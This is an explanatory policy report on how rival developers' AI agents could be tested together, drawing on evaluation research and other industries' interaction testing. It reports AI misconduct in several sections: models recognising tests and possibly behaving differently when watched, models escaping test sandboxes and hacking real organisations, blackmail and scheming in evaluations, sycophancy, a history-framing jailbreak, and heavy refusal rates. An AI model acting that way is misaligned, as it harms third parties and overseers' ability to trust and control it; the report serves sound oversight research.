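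The warehouse tests recorded only collisions and timeouts. Every robot that worked with the reference set had the same clean record, so the tests could not distinguish the future-proof robots from the others. Unless the reference set left only one possible group, a sound test would have had to reject every robot. The researchers suggest recording the robots' full paths. For the laptop negotiation, the equivalent is to keep every message and action, not just whether the agents reached a deal.

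### How far the theory fits language models

Li, Fiaschi and colleagues mention language-model agents as one reason to study compatibility, but they didn't test any. Two numbers fully describe the car they studied, and a computer can go through all 256 of their warehouse designs, but no one can list all the agents that developers might build on language models. The researchers say that working out which agents a reference test can safely admit is generally intractable, and they leave the choice of reference set as an open problem.

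Randomness is a further difficulty. The theory can allow for it by counting every outcome above a chosen likelihood. A regulator might decide that two agents are incompatible if their failure rate is above one in 1,000 runs. But 1,000 runs without a failure wouldn't be enough to show that a pair meets that limit, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in 1,000. Compatibility would therefore be an estimate, and the argument for letting A's, B's and C's agents join one after another would no longer give certainty.

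The theory also assumes a fixed range of possible agents. In practice, new designs keep appearing, and if the reference set stays the same, they can only reduce the number of future-proof agents. An agent could therefore lose its future-proof status without changing, because a competitor has released a new one. Under the theory, an updated model is also a new agent, even if it keeps its name.

However, language models may be more adaptable than robots with a fixed rule. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tests them on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. Teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored between those averages. Older game-playing agents, which learned by playing with copies of themselves,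 usually do much worse with unfamiliar partners.

If that pattern held generally, a developer could use tests with copies to predict roughly how a mixed team would perform. But the researchers call the evidence preliminary, and it comes from one pair of models in a game where all players share the same goal. The players also follow the same rules, whereas the fine-tuned drivers described earlier failed because they had learned different rules. And an average score can hide the rare disasters that a regulator cares about most.

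The paper's warning applies to language models better than its guarantee does. A regulator could use a reference set to screen out bad agents with little testing, but it shouldn't certify that the agents that pass are safe with each other. It could check how well the screening works by jointly testing ten of the 66 pairs, chosen at random, which takes 10,000 runs. If agents that passed separately often fail together, the reference set needs more members or different ones.

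### Who could run the tests

Three set-ups are possible without developers exchanging models directly. The table assumes twelve models and 1,000 runs for each pair.

| Set-up | Runs at the start | Runs after one update | What a developer hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer tests its model against rivals' public ones | 132,000 | 11,000 | Nothing |
| A neutral host runs all the models | 66,000 | 11,000 | Access to its model |
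| Each developer tests against four reference agents that a regulator hosts | 48,000 | 4,000 | Its test results |

Testing against public models could begin at once, if the rivals' terms of use allow it. A and B would each test the same pair, which duplicates work but lets one company's results check the other's. The main gap is that two unreleased models are never tested together. If A and B both release a model in the same week, neither has tested against the version that its agents are about to encounter. Each developer also assesses its own results and can withhold bad ones.

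A developer that can use a rival's public model still has to guess how the rival's customers will set up their agents. Reid and colleagues therefore regard testing against imitations of those agents as a fallback that is less realistic than a joint test.

Reid and colleagues describe a "joint evaluation gap" that arises when several organisations' agents share an environment and no single participant can see enough to test the whole system. They suggest a shared sandbox, which is a closed test environment that resembles real use. Agents from different organisations would interact there over long periods, and the participants would share the results. Collusion and deceptive bargaining are particularly hard to test any other way, because they appear only when the parties really want different things.

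They also suggest requiring joint tests in the agreement that participants sign to join a shared system. For example, an online marketplace for office equipment could refuse any purchasing agent that hadn't taken part in its tests. This needs no new law, and the tests would include the actual agents of the companies that trade there. It won't work on the open internet, where there is nothing to join and nobody knows in advance which agents will interact. Even for closed systems, the methods are unfinished. Reid and colleagues list shared test arenas as an open problem, because researchers usually assume that one organisation can assemble the whole test alone.

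A neutral host could run developers' unreleased models against each other, which neither of the other set-ups can do. But twelve companies would have to trust one organisation with early access. The host would also have to run each model without learning how it works, or keep what it learns secret.

With a reference set, only the regulator's agents need to be available to everyone. The regulator could build them on models whose weights are already public, or rent access to commercial ones. With an open model, the regulator can keep using the same version. A commercial developer might update or withdraw its model, and then results from March would no longer be comparable with results from September. But agents built on open models may not resemble the agents that do most of the trading.

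Developers can combine these set-ups so that the more expensive tests run less often. For example, a developer might use the reference set after every update and public models before a major release, while a neutral host tests the few pairs whose failure would be most damaging.

### Agents that recognise a test, and developers who train for it

All of this assumes that agents behave the same way in a test as in real use, but language models can often tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project of the research programme LASR Labs with two researchers from UK AISI, tested whether 12 models could distinguish 413 records of models being tested from 333 records of models in real use. On its scoring scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model rates the test record as more test-like 89% of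 the time.

The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies with closed models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model did best. If that continues, tests will become less reliable as the models become more capable.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because someone is watching, or worse because its actions have no real consequences. The study doesn't show how often either happens. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether the models could recognise a test, not whether they would notice one unprompted or act on it. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

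They had six models judge records of real use that each of the six had produced, and all the judges rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most natural. Which model produced a record accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. If the same is true when agents interact live in a joint test, an agent may treat one counterpart as a real customer and another as part of a test just because of how they write. A difference between two pairs' results might then reflect how realistic the test seemed rather than how well the agents work together. Reference agents would be particularly easy to recognise if every developer tested against the same four for a year.

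Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend publishing test results with a measure of how recognisable the test is, which is possible under any of the three set-ups. A tester could also copy scenarios from real transactions, with the customers' permission. For example, a laptop order with a muddled email chain and a missing attachment is more convincing than a neat paragraph of instructions.

Developers can spoil a reference test even if their models never recognise it. A company with access to the reference agents can run 100,000 practice negotiations and adjust its model until it passes. This is acceptable in the ETH Zurich theory, because the reference set exists to show developers which convention to follow. But this approach works only if passing the test guarantees good behaviour with other agents. Nobody can promise this for language models, and a developer may end up with an agent that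 behaves well only with four particular counterparts.

The regulator could keep some reference agents secret and replace them regularly, but developers can't follow a convention they haven't seen. A sensible compromise is to publish the rules that agents should follow, such as how to state a delivery date, along with a few examples. The regulator would then keep secret only the agents used for the final test. If it hosts the reference set, it can also limit how many practice runs each company gets.

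### Results that go out of date

A fixed set of reference agents becomes less representative of the market over time. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests alongside a handful of others. Six months later, it may be competing with dozens of agents for scarce slots, and those agents will have changed their strategies, partly in response to agents like it. Reid and colleagues recommend updating test environments periodically. They also suggest comparing an agent's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour, which shows whether the agent has changed even when its surroundings have changed too.

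Replacing one of the four reference agents requires all twelve developers to test against the new one, which takes 12,000 runs. That is feasible once or twice a year.

Small model updates are harder to handle, because companies make them often and may not announce them. Repeating the full tests after every update would be excessive. A tester could instead run each of the 50 scenarios twice, which takes 1,100 runs for all 11 pairs, and run the full set only if something looks different. If all 100 runs for a pair are clean, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%, so this check would catch an agent that had started to fail often but would probably miss a rare fault. A certificate should still name the exact version of the model and the software around it, or buyers will assume that it covers whatever is on sale today.

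### Test environments connected to the internet

In 2026 some tests harmed companies that had no part in them. Anthropic found three incidents in which its models reached the internet during cybersecurity exercises and broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the connection was open. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One continued even after its reasoning showed that it had recognised a target as real.

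Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models exploited a security weakness after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026) reports that Google confirmed a Gemini model broke into three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents at Anthropic and Meta to configuration errors, whereas in the July attack, OpenAI's agent found its own way out through an unknown software flaw.

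Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs out of the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six came from the same scenario, so the runs clearly weren't independent. If they had been, a tester who watched 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. The earliest incident dates from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed anything until Anthropic went looking in late July. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

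Irregular's tests figured in the incidents at all three companies, which is a serious argument against giving all the joint tests to one host. A central host for twelve developers would repeat any mistake across twelve sets of models. Compulsory testing could concentrate the work further, because few organisations have both the equipment and the trust of developers to do it. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would set up a framework for testing advanced models before deployment.

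Joint tests also involve more parties, each of which may assume that another has checked the connections. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before its tests, and watching the logs during them, would have helped it find the problem sooner. It also says its models probably wouldn't have gone online if their instructions had clearly listed which systems were off limits. An agreement for a joint test should therefore name the person who checks that the environment is closed and the person who can stop the test. The account of these incidents is Anthropic's own, and the company had an interest in describing them as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models. When it published the account, it was discussing an independent review with METR.

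Most joint tests can avoid the worst of this danger. The models in Anthropic's incidents were attempting cyberattacks, and they ran without the filters and monitoring used on the public versions. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what the models did. A test in which two agents haggle over laptops can keep the safeguards on, and it needs no internet connection except to reach the models.

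## How other industries test products that interact

Drug companies, trading firms, power equipment makers and car makers also sell or run things that have to work alongside their rivals' products. Their regulators have found several ways to test for harmful interactions, none of which requires a company to see a rival's confidential designs.

| Scheme | What the product or firm faces in the test | Who does the work and bears the cost | What rivals learn |
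|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (ICH M12) | Standard drugs that are already on sale | The company developing the drug | The warnings on the label |
| US exchanges (Regulation SCI, Rule 1004) | The exchanges' backup systems, with other firms connected | Exchanges and the members they choose | Whether the connections worked |
| EU trading algorithms | An exchange's test system | The trading firm, on a system the exchange provides | Nothing directly |
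| Bank of England crisis exercise | A fictional crisis, then the effects of everyone's answers | The participating firms and the Bank | Combined results |
| Small generators (IEEE 1547) | Standard grid conditions | The manufacturer | That the product passed |
| Automated lane keeping (UN Regulation 157) | Scripted traffic | The manufacturer | That the product passed |

### Medicines

A country with 1,000 medicines on sale has 499,500 possible pairs, and many older patients take more than two medicines at once. Drug companies can avoid testing every pair because many interactions happen through a small number of proteins. These include enzymes, mostly in the liver, that break drugs down, and transporters that carry drugs into and out of cells. If one drug blocks the enzyme that clears another, the second drug builds up in the blood. A drug can also make the body produce more of an enzyme,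 which may clear the other drug before it has worked.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies* (2024) sets out how to test whether drugs interact. It contains recommendations from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on technical standards, and took effect in the EU on November 30, 2024. According to RAPS's *ICH adopts M12 guideline on drug interaction studies*, requirements for these studies used to differ between regions, which raised costs and delayed patients' access to new drugs.

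Under M12, a company checks in the laboratory whether its drug blocks any of seven major enzymes and nine transporters, so it tests against 16 proteins instead of 1,000 other drugs. The company also works out how the body clears the drug, and usually has to study any enzyme responsible for at least 25% of that clearance.

Suppose a company is developing a tablet for high blood pressure. At the highest recommended dose, the free drug in the blood (the part that isn't attached to proteins) peaks at 0.1 micromoles per litre. The laboratory measures an inhibition constant for each enzyme, and a lower constant means that the drug blocks the enzyme more strongly. The company can rule out ordinary blocking of an enzyme in the liver if

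inhibition constant > 50 × peak concentration of free drug

The constants for six of the enzymes are well above the cut-off of 5, but the constant for CYP3A, an enzyme that clears many common medicines, is only 2. The company can try to exclude the risk with a computer model. If that fails, the company must run a study in people.

The study uses an "index" drug, whose behaviour in the body researchers already understand well. *Drug Development and Drug Interactions*, a table from the US drug regulator, the FDA, lists the sedative midazolam for the enzyme CYP3A and caffeine for another. Healthy volunteers would typically take midazolam alone and then with the new drug, while researchers track the amount of midazolam in their blood. If exposure to midazolam tripled, the new drug's label would warn doctors about other medicines that CYP3A clears, and might recommend lower doses of some, even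 though the company had tested only midazolam.

If a strong index inhibitor of an enzyme has no important effect on a new drug, the company developing it can assume that no other inhibitor of that enzyme will. The company can also predict how its drug will interact with a drug that a rival launches in the same month, provided both companies have published which enzymes are involved.

M12 covers only how one drug changes the amount of another in the body. It leaves out other interactions, such as those between two drugs that both cause drowsiness, which may be dangerous together even at normal concentrations. Researchers also lack index drugs for transporters and some enzymes. In those cases, a company has to choose medicines that its patients are likely to take, and the results are harder to apply to other medicines.

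Inadequate screening can miss a dangerous interaction, as it did with terfenadine, a hay fever drug that went on sale in the United States in 1985. An enzyme called CYP3A normally converts almost all of the drug before it can affect the heart. In 1990, doctors described a patient who had developed a dangerous heart rhythm after taking terfenadine with ketoconazole, an antifungal drug that blocks the enzyme. Warnings followed, and terfenadine left the American market in 1998. Today's laboratory tests would very probably have revealed the problem before approval.

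Under M12, companies should also consider further tests if new evidence emerges once a drug is on sale. Data collected for another purpose is rarely precise enough to confirm or rule out an interaction, so a suspected one may need a study designed to look for it. M12 took effect too recently for anyone to know whether it has reduced harm.

### Trading systems

On August 22, 2013, Nasdaq halted trading in all its listed shares for more than three hours. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, relays Nasdaq's explanation in *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014). A rival exchange, NYSE Arca, had connected to and disconnected from Nasdaq's price-publishing system more than 20 times and had sent it quotes for inaccurate share symbols. Message traffic 26 times greater than usual overwhelmed the system, and a flaw in its software kept the backup from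 taking over. Nasdaq had an interest in mentioning its competitor's part, but by its account the failure would not have happened without problems at both exchanges.

The SEC had proposed Regulation SCI five months earlier, after a series of other failures and after Superstorm Sandy exposed weaknesses in the exchanges' disaster plans. The new rules replaced an inspection programme that had been voluntary for over two decades. In 2004, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, had recommended making the programme compulsory, citing firms that hadn't properly acted on the inspectors' advice.

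Rule 1004, reproduced in FindLaw's *SCI entity business continuity and disaster recovery plans testing requirements*, requires exchanges, clearing agencies and other key operators to test their disaster plans with selected members at least once every 12 months, and to coordinate these tests across the industry. Each operator selects the members it would need to keep trading orderly after a disaster, so it can leave out small firms. The selected members have to take part. Scheduling the coordinated tests within 12 months proved difficult, and SEC staff (2019) agreed in a letter not to object if the tests fell in the same month as the year before but more than 365 days later.

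The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade association, coordinates the testing. In October 2025, the compulsory tests ran alongside a wider industry exercise for which over 90 organisations were available (SIFMA, 2025). The exchanges held simulated trading days, and firms in the wider exercise worked from backup sites. The industry's own assessment, in SIFMA's *Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test Archives*, is that the results were "generally comparable to prior tests".

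These tests show whether many firms can connect and trade at once after a disaster, but not whether rival trading programs cause harm by reacting to each other. A test day with normal traffic might also have missed the Nasdaq failure, which took an abnormal flood of messages to trigger.

The European Union requires more direct testing of trading algorithms. Its MiFID II rules, which have applied since 2018, respond to fears that algorithms might flood exchanges with orders, send duplicates or overreact to market events. Before using a new algorithm or making a major update, a trading firm must run a conformance test on the exchange's test system to check that the algorithm handles the exchange's data and order matching properly. The firm must also certify that it has tested the algorithm to avoid disorderly trading, and exchanges must provide an environment for such tests.

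The firm never sees a rival's algorithm, but it learns how its own would behave against that algorithm only as far as the test environment imitates it. The German petrol pricing programs described earlier might well have passed a test like this, because they raised margins without malfunctioning. It is hard to say how many market crashes the EU's tests have prevented, since a prevented crash leaves no record.

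### The Bank of England's crisis exercise

The Bank of England launched its system-wide exploratory scenario in 2023 to learn how financial firms' reactions to a crisis might make it worse. In March 2020, investors around the world had rushed to turn their assets into cash, and in September 2022 the Bank had to intervene in the market for gilts (British government bonds). The participants included competitors such as Barclays and HSBC, along with insurers, hedge funds and pension schemes (Bank of England, 2023). They took part voluntarily, according to the head of a hedge fund trade body in Finadium's *BoE SWES results show NBFIs struggle for repo under stress*.

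The Bank of England ran an exercise in two rounds, described in its final report (2024). It gave around 50 firms the same fictional crisis, with daily values for about 40 market prices and indicators over ten working days. Each firm worked out its losses and described what it would do. The Bank combined the answers, estimated how firms outside the exercise would behave, and looked for cases where one firm relied on something that another wouldn't provide. In the second round, it made the crisis worse to reflect the firms' combined reactions and asked them to reconsider their responses.

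The most telling mismatch involved repo, a short-term loan for which a fund gives a bank bonds as security. More than half of the participating fund managers regarded extra repo as a way to meet at least some urgent needs for cash. Judging by the banks' answers, over a third of those managers had one or more funds that no participating bank would have given extra repo. The banks' plan to lend cautiously in a crisis and the funds' plan to fall back on a loan had each looked prudent until the Bank compared them.

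Firms also misjudged the deposits they would have to give clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers. The median estimate from the clearing houses' members was nine times higher than the clearing houses' own. The mistake was on the cautious side, but the members had mostly extrapolated from recent crises, and the Bank warns that doing so could lead to underestimates next time. The Bank also found that firms would try to sell corporate bonds much faster than anyone would buy them.

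The Bank promised at the outset not to publish anything commercially sensitive or about individual firms. It removed the numbers from the axes of one chart to protect the firms' anonymity. It also told participants privately where they might have misjudged others' behaviour, so they got something useful in return for their data.

Firms in the exercise reported what they would do but did not trade, and in a real panic they might act differently. The sample also leaned towards large firms, although its members accounted for over 60% of turnover in the gilt market. The results also became outdated quickly. Firms based their answers on their positions on October 31, 2023, when hedge funds were lending more in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. A year later, hedge funds had become large borrowers. The Bank of England estimated that a similar shock in October 2024, together with a 10% cut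 in repo lending to hedge funds, could cause up to £5 billion of additional gilt sales, more than doubling the sales in the exercise.

What changed as a result is less clear. Bloomberg's *Non-Banks Are Underprepared for Times of Crisis, BOE Warns* (2024) reported that the Bank of England promised measures to reduce the risks without detailing new policies. The Bank is running a second voluntary exercise, on private markets, with 46 participants and a final report due in 2027, according to its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026).

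### Power equipment and cars

IEEE 1547 is an American technical standard for connecting solar panels, batteries and other small generators to the grid. It specifies how each device must behave at the point of connection. For example, a device must help regulate voltage and shut off if its part of the grid is disconnected from the rest. Testers check each device separately against the same set of grid conditions. Li and colleagues at ETH Zurich call this approach effective in practice, but note that it doesn't formally guarantee that the connected system is safe.

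The 2003 edition of the standard required small generators to disconnect quickly if voltage or frequency strayed too far from normal, which was harmless while there were few of them. Once solar panels supplied a good share of the power, a small disturbance could cause a serious shortage. Each device could pass the tests, but all of them would follow the same rule and disconnect together. The 2018 edition requires them to stay connected through brief disturbances. Germany had a similar problem with a rule that disconnected solar panels when the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz, and from 2012 it made grid operators modify hundreds of thousands of systems.

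Engineers could foresee this without a joint test because grid equipment follows known physics. They could calculate the combined effect from the settings of one device and the number installed.

UN Regulation 157 also relies on physics. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on a motorway, and a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority. The tests include scripted cut-ins, where another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. If the manoeuvre has been visible for long enough, the automated car must avoid a crash whenever the time left before a collision, measured as the other vehicle enters the lane, exceeds

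(closing speed ÷ 12) + 0.35 seconds

The closing speed is in metres per second, and the 12 comes from assuming the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car has to cope with any cut-in that leaves it more than about 1.2 seconds.

The formula applies regardless of who made the other vehicle. However, a scripted vehicle doesn't react to the automated car, so the test can't reveal problems that arise when two automated cars keep reacting to each other. Li and colleagues describe another standard, IEEE 2846, that lists the minimum assumptions an automated car must make about how other road users move. It doesn't specify a test, and cars that follow it may still be unsafe together.

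### What would work for AI agents

The tests for medicines most resemble testing against a reference set. Their greatest advantage is that one drug can represent many others. Midazolam can stand in for other medicines because researchers know which enzyme clears it, and a strong inhibitor can stand in for weaker ones because strength lies on a single scale. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. For example, the school district's purchasing agent might resist the most persuasive seller a tester can find, but still reveal its price ceiling to a clumsy one that asks it to fill in a spreadsheet. The fallback for medicines is to test drugs that patients often take together. This method transfers better to language models because it only requires knowing which agents often interact.

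Medicines are also easier to test because they stay the same after approval, while a developer may update its model several times a year. Car regulators already face this problem. Li and colleagues note that a single update can change two million vehicles overnight. The EU's practice of repeating the test before a major update would also suit AI agents, if a regulator could define what counts as major.

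The SEC originally wanted American exchanges to give 30 days' notice of every material change to their systems, but many firms objected that its definition of a material change would cover far too much. The SEC settled for quarterly reports of completed, current and planned changes, and it can't use those reports to delay a change. A tester could use similar reports from AI developers to decide when to repeat its tests. The reports would also reveal upcoming releases, so they should go to the regulator and not to other developers.

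Rule 1004 works because an exchange can require its members to take part in testing. An online marketplace could do the same with the agents that trade through it. On the open internet, a government would have to impose the requirement directly on developers or deployers.

The Bank of England's method is the most promising for a government that can't test rivals' models together. Suppose a regulator describes a sudden shortage of laptops to a school district and its supplier. The district says its agent will order from a second supplier if it hears nothing for ten minutes. The supplier says its agent may take an hour to reply at busy times, and then treats the order as final. The regulator can see that the district might end up with 1,000 laptops instead of the 500 it needs, although neither side has seen the other's agent.

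Banks could answer the Bank of England's questions partly from their own lending rules. A developer often can't say what its model will do in an unfamiliar situation, so it would have to run the agent and report the result. The regulator could then send the agent's actions, without the developer's name, to the other developers as the starting point for their next round. This would allow perhaps a few rounds a week, so it would suit decisions about orders and prices better than live bargaining.

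A regulator that writes common rules for agents could cause a problem like the one with the solar panels. If every purchasing agent had to cancel its order after 30 seconds of silence, one slow server could cause thousands of cancellations at once, even though each agent would pass a test of that rule on its own. Formulas would not predict the result as reliably as they do for a power grid, but a developer could find this particular problem by running many copies of its own agent against a slow server.

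## What AI developers have shared without being required to

Most of the schemes above are compulsory. A government would have less reason to copy them for AI if developers already shared what joint testing requires, or would do so if asked. Rival developers have tested each other's models at least once, and they exchange warnings about attacks. They have also announced several larger plans, most of which are too new to judge.

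### Two rivals test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on August 27. Anthropic's results are in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI's are in a report with almost the same title (OpenAI, 2025).

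Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale. Each company used the other's public API, the connection through which any paying customer's software can send requests to a model. Each company's main concession was to relax some of the safety filters that run outside the model and would have interrupted the tests.

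In Anthropic's most laborious test, an agent built on Claude invented situations, played the people in them and tried to draw bad behaviour out of OpenAI's models over long conversations. Claude also scored the results, usually without seeing which model had produced them. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 played an adviser at a wealth management firm that wanted to earn higher fees. The model proposed putting 55% of a retired widow's portfolio into shares and similar assets, including cryptocurrency and funds that triple the market's gains and losses, although she had said she was worried about volatility.

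Overall, Bowman and colleagues judged o3 and o4-mini to be as well behaved as Anthropic's own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse, including requests about drugs and bombs. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In a separate set of scenarios designed to tempt models into wrongdoing, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

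OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts, which didn't allow web search. As a result, they made few false claims but were less useful. A simple jailbreak that rephrases a harmful question as history also worked on both Claude models. They listed effective tactics for promoting racism "in the past", which OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined to do.

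OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios, 100 times each, to test whether a model would scheme. In one, an agent has to clean up the code for an evaluation and has information that its research funding will stop if the true success rate is revealed. The scenario tests whether the agent plants bugs to lower the rate. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least overall.

Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models, but neither company set out to learn how the models behave together. In Anthropic's main test, a version of Claude adapted to act as examiner held thousands of conversations with OpenAI's models, and the scores covered only the behaviour of the model being examined. The exercise does show that connecting two rivals' released models is technically easy.

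### What the companies held back in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic couldn't use any test that depends on reading a model's private reasoning, because it didn't have that text for OpenAI's models. OpenAI did have Claude's reasoning, and quotes it at length. OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 often avoided the language of deception while deceiving. A tester who wanted to know why two agents had agreed on a bad price would need the reasoning of both.

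Neither company tested the other's unreleased models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the testing, so its four tested models were no longer its newest when the results were published. Neither account mentions any exchange of customer logs or weights.

The exercise also ran into a practical problem that a joint test would share. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Bowman and colleagues attributed these mistakes almost entirely to their own set-up. If Company A's software ran Company B's sales agent in the laptop negotiation and the sale stalled, the software might be the cause. Each developer in a joint test should therefore supply the software around its own model, or at least check it.

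OpenAI's automatic grader often marked a polite redirection as a failure to refuse, and did so more often with the Claude models. After reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on one jailbreak test. They had also designed nearly all the scheming scenarios to catch OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Both companies warn against precise comparisons between their models.

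OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much work the tests took. OpenAI calls them "overall straightforward to run", though it would like more standard software and sees a role for the government institutes in providing it. Bowman and colleagues say such tests take substantial logistical effort and often require expertise in unfamiliar models. They expect these exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, and they think publishing test materials for anyone to use will achieve more.

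In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies let competitors test their models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, which cites CNBC. His plan would extend cross-evaluation to unreleased models, but no two models would be tested together. If eight companies each tested the other seven's models, they would run 56 evaluations every time they all released a new one. Musk said his rivals had not accepted the idea, so mutual testing evidently hadn't become routine a year after the pilot.

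### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers exchange information more regularly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. In testimony in June, its executive director listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

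The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the three subjects the agreement covers. "Vulnerabilities" are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a working jailbreak. "Threats" are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and whoever is behind them. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or operating without human control.

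Some interaction failures would fit under these headings. If Company A found that a hidden instruction in a price list made its purchasing agent overpay, it could report that as a vulnerability, and Company B could check its own agent for the same weakness. The confusion over "deadline" fits less well, because nobody attacked either agent, neither has a dangerous ability, and each works as its developer intended. The companies could stretch "vulnerabilities" to cover it, since the Forum's definition includes weaknesses that compromise a model's intended functionality. But someone would first have to notice that the problem came from the pairing.

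According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. This is the Forum's own account, which is hard to check because the exchanges are private. The members also seem to have shared findings they had already made, whereas a joint test would need access to the models themselves.

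Musk's xAI isn't on Meserole's list, although it has a testing agreement with the American government. DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere aren't on it either. The list also leaves out deployers, apart from members that use their own models. An online marketplace or an insurer may have better records of how different companies' agents interact than any developer.

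The exchange reportedly grew in April 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to share methods for detecting distillation by Chinese competitors and information about customers who break their terms of service. The source is a web article, *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, which credits Bloomberg, so the details deserve some caution. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, and a developer can detect it from the pattern of a customer's requests. The three companies may therefore have come close to sharing deployment data, though a company can describe a suspicious pattern without handing over anyone's conversations.

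All three companies lose money if outsiders copy their models, so they had an obvious reason to cooperate. Their interests are less aligned in a joint test. It might show that company A's purchasing agent regularly negotiates lower prices from company B's sales agent than B's customers would like. B would then have provided staff time and access for a test that helps A market its product.

In an issue brief published in May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) asks for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing. It also describes voluntary sharing with governments, in which a developer might tell an agency about a new capability or early results from its own tests. The Forum's members would benefit from legal protection, so they have a motive for saying they need it, but this doesn't settle whether competition law actually hinders sharing.

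### The standards body

In July 2026, Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis called for an American body that would test advanced models before release, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers and investment firms. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reports that under his plan, the AI industry would fund the body and the government would supervise it. Two months later, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing a standards body. OpenAI confirmed the talks on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

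The government soon dropped out of the plan. By September 24, the companies were going ahead on their own and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Li Jia (2026), summarising that report in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, writes that the White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an order, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected in public. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

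According to Li Jia, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The organisers hadn't decided whether it would run tests itself. Some of them doubted that the American government's testing office had the resources for the job, and wanted to supplement its tests.

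The reported plan doesn't cover testing models together, but two parts of it could help. A body that runs its own tests, and that three rivals trust with their models, could act as the neutral host described earlier. Its rules for incident reports could also cover which other agents were involved and whose models they used. That would take very little effort and start to supply the field evidence that is now missing.

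The membership would be a weakness, because the organisers don't expect to include Meta or the developers of open models in the first round of assessments. FINRA can discipline brokers because American law generally requires them to join it, but an AI company could choose not to join. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, worries instead that the largest companies will write rules to suit themselves. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that he has accused them of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A reference set that ran only on the founders' models would strengthen his case.

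No established news outlet appears to have reported a launch by December 4. That is still within the companies' own timetable.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Among other things, he proposed giving third-party evaluators permanent access to AI companies to verify safety measures, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

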